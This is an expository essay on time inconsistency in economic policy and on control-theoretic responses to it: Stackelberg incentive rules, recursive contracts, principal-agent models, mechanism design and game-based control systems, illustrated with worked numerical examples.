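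The loop usually settled on a policy, but whenever it did, Kydland and Prescott found another feedback rule that did better, typically by a substantial amount. In one case, the economy's performance improved over the first two rounds but worsened after the third, and the loop settled on a policy clearly inferior to offering no credit. In another, the loop never settled, and the economy's swings grew with every round.

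Chatelain and Ralf say that this simulation has nothing to do with time inconsistency, because the government's error is misjudging how firms behave. That is true while the loop is running, but once it settles, the government estimates firms' behavior correctly and its policy is still worse than it could be.

### The same fault in control engineering

Control engineers had found the flaw four years earlier. Simaan and Cruz (1973), in *Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games*, studied leaders and followers whose inputs depend on both time and the state of the game. They concluded that the best policy for the leader to announce before the game starts is not the best from any later starting time. Simaan, who was a doctoral student at the time, has told Chatelain and Ralf that his supervisor, Jose Cruz, at first doubted the result.

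Cruz (1975) explained this case to economists in *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games*. The follower faces an ordinary control problem, and the principle of optimality holds for it as long as the leader sticks to the announced policy. The principle generally fails for the leader. A leader that recomputes its policy at regular intervals may carry out only the first part of each plan, and its policy may fluctuate.

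Cruz also offered a remedy, in which the leader works backwards from the last stage and considers only policies that it will still want to follow when each stage arrives. He recommended this strategy for an economic stabilisation problem that Kydland and Prescott presented in 1973.

The remedy protects the leader against its own changes of mind, but it gives up the benefits of commitment. The inflation example can be treated as a two-stage game in which the public forms its expectation and the controller then sets inflation. Solving it backwards gives p = 2 and a loss of 8. Cruz's strategy is what Kydland and Prescott call the consistent policy.

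Kydland (1976), in *Decentralized Stabilization Policies*, cites the engineers Simaan and Cruz and notes that a dominant player will generally not want to carry out its original plan, so he prefers the version solved backwards in time. He applied it to a small model of the American economy in which the fiscal authorities set the deficit and the Federal Reserve sets the interest rate. When the fiscal authorities moved first in each period, both sides did slightly better than when neither led, and the fiscal authorities' loss fell by about 3.5 percent. A leader can therefore gain from moving first within a period even if it cannot bind itself for longer.

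### How much foresight the argument needs

Kydland and Prescott concede that control theory would be the right tool if people formed expectations mechanically from past prices. Those expectations would then be part of the state, like the memory of any agent that follows a fixed rule.

Suppose the public always expects last period's inflation, and the controller counts a loss one period later as a fraction d of the same loss today. At a steady inflation rate p, output is normal. A little extra inflation today adds 2p per unit to the loss directly and subtracts 4 per unit by raising output. It also raises the inflation the public expects next period, which adds 4d per unit. These effects balance when 2p + 4d = 4, or p = 2(1 − d). For d = 0.9, inflation settles at 0.2 and the loss at 4.04 per period, close to the loss of 4 under commitment.

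A patient controller does better against a public that mechanically bases its expectations on past inflation than against a foresighted one. High inflation now makes the mechanical public expect more of it next period, which gives the controller a reason to hold back. A foresighted public ignores past inflation and works out the controller's next move afresh each period, so restraint now does not lower the inflation it expects later.

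Real people presumably fall in between. Kydland and Prescott say that "partial predictability of policy is sufficient to invalidate the use of optimal control theory." This is correct if it means the computed policy is no longer optimal, but the damage may be small. Suppose a share of the public foresees the controller's choice and the rest always expect zero. The expectation e is then the average over both groups.

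| Share of the public with foresight | Loss if the controller takes expectations as fixed | Loss under the best commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 3.56 | 3.20 |
| 80% | 5.56 | 3.85 |
| 100% | 8.00 | 4.00 |

A fixed rule of zero inflation gives a loss of 4 in every row. More than about 59 percent of the public must have foresight for this rule to beat the controller that decides afresh. How much people adjust to a new policy is an empirical question, which economists have studied by testing the Lucas critique.

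### What commitment would change

The argument also holds only if the controller cannot commit to a plan. Kydland and Prescott's optimal plan is the solution to an optimisation problem, so they have shown that the government should not solve that problem again every period. Calvo noted in 1978 that no inconsistency arises if the government optimises once and then keeps to the result. Recursive methods have since made it possible to find such plans by dynamic programming. Lars Ljungqvist and Thomas Sargent write in their 2012 textbook that later work has overturned Prescott's "pessimism" about optimal control.

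To get commitment, Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough for the public to notice any departure, and they proposed that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that would take effect only after two years. The delay reverses the order of moves. If the controller has to fix p before the public forms its expectation e, it knows that e will equal p, so it picks zero.

A government can also delegate the decision to someone with different aims. Chatelain and Ralf describe Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 proposal for a "conservative" central banker, who cares less about output than society does. In the inflation example, a banker who gives the output term a quarter of the weight society gives it would choose p = 0.5. The loss by society's measure would be 4.25, even though the banker is free to decide afresh every time.

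Reputation may be enough to make the controller keep its word. Suppose the public expects zero inflation as long as inflation has always been zero, but expects inflation of 2 forever after any lapse. A controller that breaks its word has a loss of 2 instead of 4 once, then 8 instead of 4 in every later period. It does at least as well by keeping its word if 4d/(1 − d) is at least 2, which is true when the discount factor d is one third or more. This public is just as foresighted as the one that produced a loss of 8, but it treats past inflation as evidence about the controller.

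Some economists doubted that the problem was serious in practice. John Taylor objected in 1983 that society seems to have found ways to keep to the better policy in other well-known cases of time inconsistency, such as honouring patents after granting them, and that it was hard to see why inflation would be different. Alan Blinder later pointed out that Paul Volcker at the Federal Reserve and Margaret Thatcher in Britain brought inflation down around 1980 despite the deep recessions this caused, when the theory implied that they would give in to the temptation to inflate. Their success is evidence against the theory's prediction of high inflation but not against its logic, because officials who disliked inflation enough would also bring it down in the model.

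### Feedback and discretion

The word "discretion" in Kydland and Prescott's title has caused some confusion because it has two meanings. Chatelain and Ralf trace the first, any policy that responds to the business cycle, to Milton Friedman, who opposed such policies in 1948. For Kydland and Prescott, discretion means choosing the best action again each period. A thermostat that responds to temperature by a fixed rule has discretion in Friedman's sense but not in theirs.

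Their argument therefore does not count against feedback. The policies that outperformed the consistent policy in their tax-credit model were themselves feedback rules. Their paper did recommend constant money growth and constant tax rates, but as a safer course until economists had a tested theory of business cycles.

Fixed settings carry risks as well. In a model of Taylor's that Chatelain and Ralf discuss, inflation rises when output is above normal, and output falls when the interest rate exceeds inflation. With both measured as deviations from their long-run levels, next period's inflation is

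x(t+1) = x(t) − h·(i(t) − x(t))

where i is the interest rate and h combines the strength of the two effects. If the central bank holds i at zero, inflation multiplies by 1 + h each period and grows without limit. If it sets i = F·x, inflation multiplies by 1 − h(F − 1), which is below one only if F is greater than one. With h = 0.2 and F = 1.5, a deviation shrinks by 10 percent per period. The public in this model looks backwards, so the Lucas critique applies to h, but the model is enough to show that a fixed setting is not safe by default.

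In 1993 Taylor proposed that the Federal Reserve set its interest rate at 1.5 times inflation, plus half the output gap, plus 1. The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. An engineer would call this proportional feedback. Friedman would have called it discretion, but Taylor called it a policy rule, and that usage has prevailed.

### How the two sides answered each other

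In the 1970s, the two camps often answered different questions. Garbade (1975), in *Discretion in the Choice of Macroeconomic Policies*, reported significant gains from feedback control over fixed settings. This was a reply to Friedman, and it left open whether the government should reconsider its feedback rule every period. In 1975, Kydland presented his work at a conference on economic dynamics and control. David Kendrick, who attended, remembered the reaction of an engineer standing next to him as typical: "no problem — you just have to treat it like a game theory problem".

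Kydland and Prescott could have agreed with that, since their paper also describes planning as a game. But treating planning as a game does not settle whether the controller can commit, and in the inflation example the result is 4 or 8 depending on whether it can.

Work on control models in economics nevertheless declined fast. Kendrick thought economists had overreacted and thrown "the baby out with the bath water". Blinder complained in 1982 that in America one only had to scream "Lucas critique!" to end a conversation. Chatelain and Ralf, who openly favor control, blame the decline on exaggerated conclusions by Lucas, Kydland and Prescott. They estimate that robust control reached macroeconomics more than fifteen years late as a result.

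Few economists would now defend the claim in its original form. Rausser thinks the critique defeats "a particular naïve optimal control model", but not dynamic modelling in general. He is also wary of rescuing control theory by assuming commitment, which he says would solve the problem "vacuously", because a government usually cannot bind its successors. He favours models in which the policymaker's rule and the public's rule form a Nash equilibrium. In such a model, each person is too small to affect policy, so nobody tries to manipulate the government as the factory manager did in the ratchet model. In the inflation example, this approach again gives p = 2 if the public ignores the controller's record. The tools of control theory still work, but they calculate the loss from being unable to commit and do not remove it.

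Central banks kept using optimal control. In 2012 Janet Yellen, then vice chair of the Federal Reserve, described a calculation that used the Fed's main model of the American economy to find a path for interest rates. The chosen path minimised the sum of the squared deviations of unemployment from 5.5 percent and of inflation from 2 percent, plus the squared quarterly changes in the interest rate. The sum covered the period to the end of 2025, so later officials would have had to follow a path they had not chosen.

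## The case for incentives announced in advance

A controller that can commit, and that acts after seeing the plant's move, can announce how its own move will depend on the plant's. In the two-by-two game, committing to fixed odds gave the controller at most 2.5. It can get 2.99 on average by announcing that it will answer Left with Down, and Right with Up 99 times out of 100 and Down the other time. The plant then gets 0 from Left and an average of 0.01 from Right, so it goes Right.

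Control theorists call this kind of rule an incentive strategy, and they call the game an inverse or reversed Stackelberg game. Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981), in *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability*, stress that the leader announces first but acts second. *Incentive Stackelberg Mean-payoff Games* (2015) proves that a leader who can commit does at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium, and that a leader who can also pay incentives does at least as well as one who can only commit.

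Supporters of this approach want to turn the game back into a control problem. The controller works out what it would do if it controlled both inputs, then looks for a rule under which the plant's best response is to carry out its part of that plan.

### Building the rule

Ho and colleagues start with the team problem, in which the plant works for the controller. They then calculate how a plant that pursues its own payoff would respond to any announced rule, and search for a rule under which that response matches the team solution.

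Suppose v is the plant's effort and u is a reward, or a penalty if negative. The controller's cost is (v − 1)² + u² and the plant's is v² − 2u. The controller wants v = 1, but rewards and penalties both add to its cost. Without a rule, the plant picks v = 0, the controller picks u = 0, and the controller's cost is 1. Committing to a fixed u does not help, since the plant picks v = 0 whatever u is.

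In the team solution, v = 1 and u = 0, and the controller's cost is 0. The controller announces u = v − 1. The plant's cost becomes

v² − 2(v − 1) = (v − 1)² + 1

which is lowest at v = 1. The controller gets its best possible outcome and pays nothing, while the plant's cost rises from 0 to 1.

Zheng and Başar (1982), in *Existence and derivation of optimal affine incentive schemes for Stackelberg games*, give a general formula. For a desired outcome (u*, v*), the rule is

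u = u* − Q·(v − v*), with Q = (∂J/∂v) / (∂J/∂u)

where J is the plant's cost and the slopes are those at the desired outcome. A small change in v then affects the plant's cost directly and through u, and the two effects cancel. In the example, Q is 2/(−2) = −1, which gives u = v − 1 again.

The formula works under five conditions:

- The controller observes the plant's action exactly.
- The controller can announce the rule and enforce it.
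- The plant's cost is smooth.
- The plant's cost responds to u near the desired outcome.
- The outcomes that the plant likes at least as much as the desired one form a strictly convex set, meaning a region with no dents or flat edges.

The last condition ensures that the rule's straight line touches the region only at the desired outcome. Here the region consists of the curve u = (v² − 1)/2 and all points above it, and the line u = v − 1 touches it only at v = 1.

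Ho and colleagues give an example in which the controller's decision enters the plant's payoff with weight h. One term in the slope of their rule is (1 − h)/h, which grows without limit as h approaches zero. At h = 0 no rule works, because the controller's decision has no effect on the plant's payoff.

None of these conditions concerns the controller's own cost, so the method can produce almost any outcome, including terrible ones for the plant. The rule u = 10(v − 10) makes the plant choose v = 10 at a cost of 100, because at v = 0 it would face a penalty of 100, which would bring its cost to 200. Real penalties are limited, and if the largest is L, the plant can always pick v = 0 and lose at most 2L. A controller that offers no reward therefore cannot get more than v = √(2L), and needs an L of at least one half to get v = 1.

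### When the controller misjudges the plant

The controller also has to know the plant's cost near the desired outcome. Suppose effort costs the plant k·v² instead of v², but the controller still announces u = v − 1. The plant then picks v = 1/k. If k = 2, v is 0.5, the controller has to impose a penalty of 0.5, and the controller's cost is 0.5.

Many other rules produce v = 1 when k = 1, and some tolerate errors better. Başar notes that this freedom lets a designer make the rule more robust. For example, the controller could add a curved term and announce u = (v − 1) − 2(v − 1)². The table compares the two rules.

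| Plant's actual effort cost (k) | Controller's cost, straight rule | Controller's cost, curved rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 0.57 |

With no rule, the cost is 1 in every row, so the straight rule does harm only when the controller is badly wrong. The curved rule does better because it penalizes large shortfalls more. At v = 0 its penalty is 3 instead of 1, and the controller would have to be willing to impose it.

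Some researchers have tried to design incentives without full knowledge of the plant. *Incentive Design and Utility Learning via Energy Disaggregation* (2013) combines incentive design with learning what the follower wants. *Model-free Resilient Controller Design based on Incentive Feedback Stackelberg Game and Q-learning* (2024) applies the straight-line rule to a dynamic system and pairs it with Q-learning, which estimates the value of actions from experience. Learning about the plant this way can bring back the ratchet problem.

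### Whether the plant believes the rule

Suppose the controller has announced u = v − 1 and the plant picks v = 0 anyway. The controller's cost would be 1 + 1 = 2 if it carried out the penalty and 1 if it didn't. If the plant expects the controller not to carry out the penalty, the plant picks v = 0 and has a cost of 0.

The plant's effort is proportional to how strongly it believes the controller will enforce the rule. If it expects enforcement with probability b, and u = 0 otherwise, its expected cost is v² − 2b(v − 1), so it chooses v = b. When b = 1/2, the plant supplies half the effort it would if it were certain of enforcement, and the controller then has to decide whether to punish it.

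Ho and colleagues recognized this problem and advised designers to avoid threats that would hurt the leader too much to be believable. Zheng and Başar prefer straight-line rules partly because they put less pressure on the follower than rules that impose a harsh penalty for the slightest deviation. Straight-line rules help when the deviation is small. If v = 0.9, the penalty is only 0.1, and the controller loses 0.01 by imposing it. But the plant can also test the rule with a large deviation, and then the controller loses as much by imposing the penalty as the rule was meant to save.

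Some rules are easy to believe because the controller benefits from enforcing them. In an example from Ho and colleagues, an electricity company sets a price schedule and customers decide how much to use. Suppose the customers act as a single buyer who values the next unit at 10 − q after using q units. The company can generate up to 6 units, generating q units costs it q²/2, and a regulator limits its profit to 1.5 per unit. The company does best by selling all 6 units for 27, which covers its cost of 18 and leaves a profit of 9. It can do this by charging 4 per unit plus a fixed charge of 3. Customers then buy 6 units, the point at which the next unit is worth only 4 to them. They have no reason to doubt the schedule, since the company gains by collecting the bill.

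The example of u = v − 1 also assumes that the plant cannot leave. If it could walk away at a cost of 0, it would reject a rule that leaves it with a cost of 1. The controller's best offer would then be a reward of about 0.30 for an effort of about 0.77, which leaves the plant exactly as well off as if it had walked away. The controller's cost would be 0.14, still far below 1. But once the plant has done the work, the controller could lower its cost by 0.09 by withholding the reward. Unlike a threat that works, which adds nothing to the controller's cost, a promised reward adds to it every time the controller keeps the promise.

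### Watching the plant over time

In a dynamic system the controller and the plant may move at the same time in every period, so the controller can respond to the plant only one period later. It can usually work out what the plant did from the previous state, the current state and its own last input. Başar says that in games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, a leader needs only the current and previous states to reach its lowest possible cost. Control theorists in the 1970s had considered the leader's problem close to impossible to solve directly.

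This uses the same freedom that gave Başar's miniature game its many equilibria. Başar calls the multiplicity "a blessing" for a leader, who can choose the rule that suits it best. The punishment for a deviation can last one period or the rest of the game, and Ho and colleagues suggest that each choice may have its own advantages.

This approach also avoids part of the time inconsistency that Simaan and Cruz found. The desired outcome is the one the controller would choose if it controlled both inputs, so the rest of the plan stays optimal for the controller as long as the plant cooperates. The controller has a reason to abandon the plan only if the plant deviates.

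But the approach needs good measurements. If a firm sees only the total hours a contractor works on two tasks, the firm can influence the total, but the contractor will divide the hours to suit itself. For such cases, Zheng and Başar first work out how the plant would choose the unobserved part, then build a rule for the part the controller can see. The result is the best a controller can get with those measurements, but it is usually worse than the team solution.

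*Affine Incentive Schemes for Stochastic Systems with Dynamic Information* (Başar, 1984) adds uncertainty about the state of the world. The controller sees the plant's action and everything the plant knows, and may also have private information. Under similar conditions, there is still an optimal rule that is a straight line in the plant's action, but its slope may depend on the controller's information. In Başar's numerical example, one optimal rule has a slope that varies with the controller's private information, and a simpler one has a constant slope.

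### Treating promises as part of the state

Threats do not work on every plant. A government can hardly punish each of thousands of investors for investing too little, but it can offer a tax credit that all of them foresee. Let v(t) be investment in period t and u(t) the credit. Suppose investors respond to the credit they expect next period:

v(t) = u(t+1)

The controller's cost in each period is (v − 1)² + u². If it chooses the credit u anew each period, investment has already been made and the credit would only add to its cost, so it sets u = 0. Investors expect this and invest nothing, so v = 0 and the controller's cost is 1 per period.

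Backward calculation fails here because today's investment depends on tomorrow's credit. In 1980 Kydland and Prescott showed that dynamic programming can still solve problems like this if the state includes a variable that records the government's earlier commitments. In the example, this variable can be the promised credit, p.

At the start of a period, the controller owes the credit p that investors counted on when they invested. It has to set u = p. It then promises a credit p′ for the next period, which makes today's investment v = p′. Let W(p) be the lowest total cost from now on, with costs one period later counting a fraction d as much. Then

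W(p) = min over p′ of [p² + (p′ − 1)² + d·W(p′)]

This is an ordinary dynamic programming equation, with p as the state and p′ as the input. The old promise affects the total only through p², so W(p) is p² plus a constant. The best new promise therefore minimises (p′ − 1)² + d·p′², which gives

p′ = 1/(1 + d)

For d = 0.9, the controller promises a credit of 0.53 and gets investment of 0.53. Its cost is 0.50 per period, half its cost when it decides afresh each period. In the first period it owes nothing, so it pays no credit.

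W(p) is lowest at p = 0, so the controller is still tempted to cancel its outstanding promise every period. The equation gives the best plan for a controller that cannot reset p and so must keep its promises. It also assumes that investors believe a promise and that the controller knows exactly how they respond to it.

Marcet and Marimon's *Recursive Contracts* (2019) develops another version for a broad class of problems in which today's choices depend on future policy. Solutions to these problems do not satisfy the usual Bellman equation. Their method carries forward a Lagrange multiplier instead of the promise itself. The multiplier summarizes past commitments and changes the weights in the controller's later decisions.

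In the tax-credit example, a controller starting from scratch minimises u², so it chooses u = 0. A controller that puts weight m on its past commitments minimises u² − 2mu, so it chooses u = m. The correct weight is m = (1 − v)/d, where v is last period's investment. This weight is high when investment was far below 1, because a larger promise would then have been worth more. With d = 0.9 and v ≈ 0.53, m ≈ 0.53, and the controller pays exactly the credit that investors expected.

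The solution to the new equation is a saddle point. The controller chooses its actions to minimise a cost that includes penalties for broken commitments, while the prices take the values that maximise it. The method can have problems when there are several solutions or several possible prices. Marimon and Werner (2021), in *The envelope theorem, Euler and Bellman equations, without differentiability*, extend the theory to such cases.

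### Paying for effort the controller cannot see

An owner who hires a manager usually sees the results but not the effort, so the owner cannot base a rule on the manager's action. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Here too, the owner, as controller, can make dynamic programming work again by adding to the state the payoff promised to the manager from now on.

Suppose output in each period is x = a + noise, where a is the manager's effort, and effort costs the manager a²/2. The noise averages zero, and the owner pays once, at the end. Let Y be the manager's promised payoff, counting the final payment and subtracting the cost of future effort. The owner updates it by the rule

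Y(t+1) = Y(t) + z²/2 + z·(x(t) − z)

where z sets how strongly the promise responds to output. The term z²/2 repays the effort that the owner expects, and the last term rewards or punishes surprises. If the promise is 10 and z is 0.5, output of 0.5 raises the promise to 10.125, while output of 2.5 raises it to 11.125.

A manager who chooses effort a can expect, on average,

Y + z²/2 + z·(a − z) − a²/2 = Y − (a − z)²/2

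This is highest at a = z, where it equals Y. The owner therefore knows how much effort each z will bring without solving a new problem for every possible contract. At the end, the owner pays the manager the final value of Y.

The owner now has a control problem with Y as a state and z as an input. The owner gains z − z²/2 per period on average, so it sets z = 1 if the manager is indifferent to risk. The manager then bears every gain and loss. A manager who dislikes risk needs compensation for bearing it, so the owner chooses a smaller z.

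Cvitanić, Possamaï and Touzi (2015), in *Dynamic programming approach to Principal-Agent problems*, do this in continuous time for a much wider range of problems. They first consider only contracts in which the promise follows a rule of this kind, then prove, under fairly mild technical conditions, that no other contract would be better for the owner. If the manager can also change how risky output is, the promise has to depend on the measured volatility of output as well as on output itself.

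Cvitanić and colleagues credit Stephen Spear and Sanjay Srivastava with using the promised payoff as a state in discrete time, but were inspired mainly by Yuliy Sannikov's continuous-time work. In Sannikov's model, the owner pays the manager over time and may fire the manager. The mathematics can be delicate because the owner controls how much the promised payoff fluctuates. *Principal-Multiagents problem under equivalent changes of measure* (2022) warns that the conclusions of this approach are incomplete without enough regularity.

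The owner has to know what effort costs the manager and how it affects output, though it does not have to see the effort itself. If effort costs a² instead of a²/2, a manager facing z = 1 will supply only half the effort the owner expects. The owner also has to pay what it promised at the end, when it would rather pay nothing, but an enforceable contract ensures that it does.

### Getting the plant to reveal what it knows

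Sometimes the plant knows something the controller needs to know before it can choose the desired outcome. Economists call the study of this problem mechanism design. *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (Chremos and Malikopoulos, 2022) introduces it to engineers with an example from the economist Eric Maskin. A parent wants to divide a cake between two children so that each thinks the division is fair. The parent doesn't know how the children see the pieces, so one child cuts and the other chooses. The child who cuts has a reason to make pieces it considers equal, and the other can take whichever piece it prefers.

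A mechanism is incentive compatible if each participant does best by reporting its information truthfully. Ho and colleagues describe such a mechanism for a firm with two divisions, based on work by Theodore Groves and Martin Loeb. Headquarters has a scarce resource to allocate, and only the divisions know how much they can earn from it.

Suppose there are 10 units, and a division that receives u units earns θu − u²/2. Headquarters knows this formula but not the value of θ for either division. The true values are 14 for division A and 12 for division B. The firm earns most when the next unit is worth the same to both, which gives

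u for A = 5 + (θ for A − θ for B)/2

With truthful reports, A gets 6 units and earns 66, while B gets 4 and earns 40. But if A reports 18, it gets 8 units and earns 80. B's earnings fall to 22, so A gains 14 while the firm as a whole loses 4.

Headquarters can fix this by charging each division for the earnings that its share takes away from the other. B would earn 70 with all 10 units, so A pays 70 − 40 = 30 when it reports truthfully and 70 − 22 = 48 when it exaggerates.

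| Division A's report | Units for A | A's earnings | A's charge | A's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (true) | 6 | 66 | 30 | 36 |
| 18 | 8 | 80 | 48 | 32 |

The charge makes A's net payoff equal to the firm's total earnings minus a number that A cannot affect. A therefore wants the same allocation as headquarters, and gets it by reporting the truth. Because headquarters calculates the charge from B's report, A should tell the truth even if it knows that B has lied, as Ho and colleagues point out.

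Headquarters no longer needs to know θ, but it does need to know the formula for earnings. If A's earnings do not follow θu − u²/2 for any θ, no report from A is fully accurate. Headquarters will then miscalculate what B's units cost A, and B may do better by misreporting. The mechanism also assumes that each division values a unit of charge exactly as much as a unit of earnings. A division whose managers care more about size than profit would still exaggerate its θ.

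The payments create another difficulty. A pays 30 and B pays 24, so headquarters collects 54. A firm can keep this money, but a group of neighbours sharing a water supply would want it back, and a refund that depends on their reports could give them a new reason to lie. Headquarters could instead pay each division a bonus equal to the other's earnings, without subtracting anything. The divisions would still tell the truth, but the bonuses would total 106, everything the firm earns.

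The divisions can also cheat together. If both understate θ by 2, the allocation stays the same because it depends only on the difference between the reports. A's charge falls from 30 to 18 and B's from 24 to 16, so both gain at headquarters' expense. The agreement is not entirely stable, since A could gain 1 more by secretly reporting the truth. But that is little compared with the 12 that A gains from the agreement, and two divisions that deal with each other every year may well keep to it.

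Chremos and Malikopoulos describe applications of the theory in communication networks, power grids, transport and security. In transport, travellers know how much they value their time and how much delay they can tolerate. The theory usually assumes that participants know everything about the game and consistently pursue their own objectives. Chremos and Malikopoulos note that behavioural economists have questioned whether people always do what is best for themselves.

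A controller with private information can influence the plant without payments or penalties by choosing what to tell it. Başar treats this as another way to induce the behaviour a leader wants. Suppose a main road is congested on 30 days out of 100, and drivers take a detour only if they think congestion is more likely than not. The road authority wants them to take the detour every day. Without information they never take it, and with accurate information they take it on 30 days. If the authority commits to issuing a warning on all 30 congested days and on 29 of the 70 clear ones, slightly more than half the warnings are correct, so drivers take the detour on all 59 days with a warning. But the authority would like to issue warnings on the remaining clear days too, and if drivers expected that, they would ignore every warning.

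## The case for regulating agents in equilibrium

A central bank sets one interest rate for every firm in the country and cannot offer each firm a separate incentive. How a firm responds also depends on what the others do. Zhang and colleagues propose game-based control systems for cases like this. A regulator decides first, and the agents below it then pursue their own payoffs in a game among themselves. If they reach a Nash equilibrium, the regulator controls the system by controlling that equilibrium.

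Zhang and colleagues want to ask the usual questions of control theory about the equilibrium: whether the regulator can bring the system to any chosen state (controllability), keep it near a chosen state (stabilisation), and learn how it works from measurements (identification). In one of their examples, a patient using a rehabilitation robot tries to reduce both movement errors and effort. The patient and the robot may settle into an equilibrium in which the motion is unstable, and a regulator above both would then have to stabilise it.

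### A push that the agents partly undo

Suppose two people share an office. The temperature is x degrees above the building manager's target, and

x = v1 + v2 + u

where u is what the manager adds with the central system, and v1 and v2 are what the two people add with their own heaters. Negative numbers mean cooling. Person i wants the temperature to be ti but dislikes running the heater, and so minimises

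(x − ti)² + vi²

The best choice is vi = ti − x. Putting both choices into the first equation gives the equilibrium temperature:

x = (t1 + t2 + u)/3

Let t1 = 2 and t2 = 1. If the manager does nothing, x is 1. A manager who takes the heaters' output as fixed applies −1 and expects to hit the target, but the two people turn up their heaters and x falls only to 2/3. The input that hits the target is −3.

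A manager who repeats the mistaken calculation every day will still approach the target, because the deviation shrinks by a third each time, from 1 to 0.67, 0.44, 0.30 and so on. The office manager recovers, unlike the controller in the inflation example, because cooling carries no penalty for the manager and no conflict remains once x is zero.

The manager can choose any temperature but not every equilibrium, because person 1 always heats by one degree more than person 2 (v1 − v2 = t1 − t2). In *Regulation on Nash Equilibriums in Game-Based Control Systems*, Yu and Zhang therefore distinguish between controlling the state and controlling the equilibrium.

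If heating costs person 1 nothing, the manager has no control over the temperature, because person 1 picks whatever v1 makes x equal to 2. When the manager cools by 3, person 1 heats by 6 instead of 3, and the temperature stays the same. If heating costs person 1 a little, say 0.01·v1², the manager can still reach the target, but only with an input of −201. Controllability is a yes-or-no property, so a system can be controllable even though the input it requires may be too large to be practical.

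Costly effort does not guarantee control either if the regulator and the agent care about different things. Suppose a government spends u on research and a firm spends v. The government cares about the total, u + v. A unit of public research is worth g times as much to the firm as a unit of its own, and the firm minimises (g·u + v − 4)² + v². It therefore spends 2 − g·u/2, which makes the total

u + v = 2 + (1 − g/2)·u

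If g = 1, each unit of public spending raises the total by half a unit. If g = 2, the total stays at 2 whatever the government spends, and if g = 3, public spending lowers the total.

### The linear-quadratic model

Most work on game-based control systems uses linear dynamics and quadratic costs. With two agents, the state x, now a list of numbers, follows

dx/dt = A·x + B·u + B1·v1 + B2·v2

The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and the B matrices describe how the inputs affect it. In Yu and Zhang's version, agent i minimises

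½·x(T)ᵀ·Qi·x(T) + ½·∫ viᵀ·Ri·vi dt

The first term depends on the state at the final time T, and the second is a penalty on effort. The matrix Ri is positive definite, so any nonzero action by an agent makes this penalty positive. Other versions also have a term that depends on the state before T.

The regulator announces its whole path of inputs in advance. The agents then choose their own paths at the same time, knowing the initial state, the model and the announcement. Pontryagin's maximum principle gives the conditions for a Nash equilibrium. Each agent has a list of shadow prices, λi(t), which measure how much its cost would rise if the state were slightly higher at time t. They satisfy

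vi = −Ri⁻¹·Biᵀ·λi

dλi/dt = −Aᵀ·λi, with λi(T) = Qi·x(T)

The agent pushes harder when its prices are high and less when effort is expensive. Substituting this into the dynamics gives

dx/dt = A·x − S1·λ1 − S2·λ2 + B·u, with Si = Bi·Ri⁻¹·Biᵀ

The state and the two costate vectors together form a linear system three times the size of the original. Unlike an ordinary plant, this system has conditions at both ends, because the state is known at the start but the conditions on the costates apply at the end. An agent's costate today therefore depends on inputs that the regulator has announced for later, so the equations account for the agent's foresight.

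A one-dimensional case shows the similarity to the office. Let A = 0, set all the other coefficients to 1, and let U be the regulator's total push over the period. Each agent's price is constant and equal to x(T), so each agent pushes at a steady rate of −x(T). The final state is

x(T) = (x(0) + U)/(1 + 2T)

For T = 1, the agents again undo two thirds of any push, so a regulator starting from zero has to push by 3 to end at 1. For T = 10 it has to push by 21, because the agents have longer to resist, and the same total resistance takes less squared effort when spread over more time.

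### Testing for controllability

In an ordinary linear system, an input moves the state directly in the directions given by B. The dynamics then carry the effect into the directions A·B, A²·B and so on. Rudolf Kalman's test is whether these directions span the state space.

Zhang and Guo gave algebraic conditions for the game to be controllable in *Controllability of Nash equilibrium in game-based control system* (2019). According to *The topology in the game controllability of multiagent systems* (Guo, Ji and Liu, 2022), these conditions reduce the question to whether the enlarged system is controllable. To check this, the engineer builds the same chain of directions from the enlarged matrices. The agents' prices adjust to the whole announced path, so the test must include that adjustment to determine which final states the regulator can reach.

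When agents care only about the final state and their own effort, and the equilibrium is unique, Yu and Zhang's formula gives the final state as an invertible matrix times the state the regulator would have produced with passive agents. The regulator can therefore reach every state exactly when it could have done so with passive agents, although it may need much larger inputs. But a regulator that cares about only one part of the state can still lose control of that part, as the government does in the research example with g = 2.

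Later work extends the tests to other systems. Liu and Yu (2023), in *Controllability Gramian for Stochastic Game-Based Systems*, relate control of systems with random dynamics to whether a certain matrix is invertible. *Exact Controllability for Mean-Field Type Linear Game-Based Control Systems* (2023) covers mean-field systems, whose dynamics also depend on averages, and gives a Kalman-type test when the coefficients do not change over time.

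Guo, Ji and Liu look for conditions an engineer can check from a diagram of the network connecting the agents. In ordinary networks, a leader may be unable to separate nodes in equivalent positions, and the three conjecture that this limit disappears when the nodes play a game. The conjecture cannot be true in general, because swapping two agents with equivalent positions, the same costs and the same starting point leaves the game unchanged. If the equilibrium is unique, the two agents therefore behave identically in it, whatever the regulator does.

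They also replace the formula for the agents' response, arguing that the earlier one holds only if the regulator's input is zero. This argument appears to be mistaken. The office manager's input changes the temperature, but each person still follows vi = ti − x. In Yu and Zhang's equations for the linear model, the announced input likewise affects the path of the state but does not appear in the agents' formula.

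### Stabilising the system and helping the agents

*Stackelberg Method to Stabilize Game-Based Control System* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) derives a necessary and sufficient condition for stabilisation with one agent when the regulator must use a feedback rule that is linear in the state. The agent minimises its own cost over an infinite horizon, while the regulator only wants deviations to die out. *Adaptive Stabilization of Noncooperative Stochastic Differential Games* (Liu and Guo, 2024) studies stabilisation when neither the regulator nor the players know the system matrices. In this model, one player's gain is the other's loss.

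*Dynamic Feedback Strategies Design of Discrete-Time Game-Based Control Systems* (Cai, Gao and Peng, 2023) allows several regulators, each with its own view of how the whole system should perform. It gives conditions under which an equilibrium exists and an algorithm for finding each regulator's feedback policy. The conditions are necessary because an equilibrium does not always exist. For example, if two managers of the same office want different temperatures and can heat and cool for free, neither has a reason to stop adjusting the temperature.

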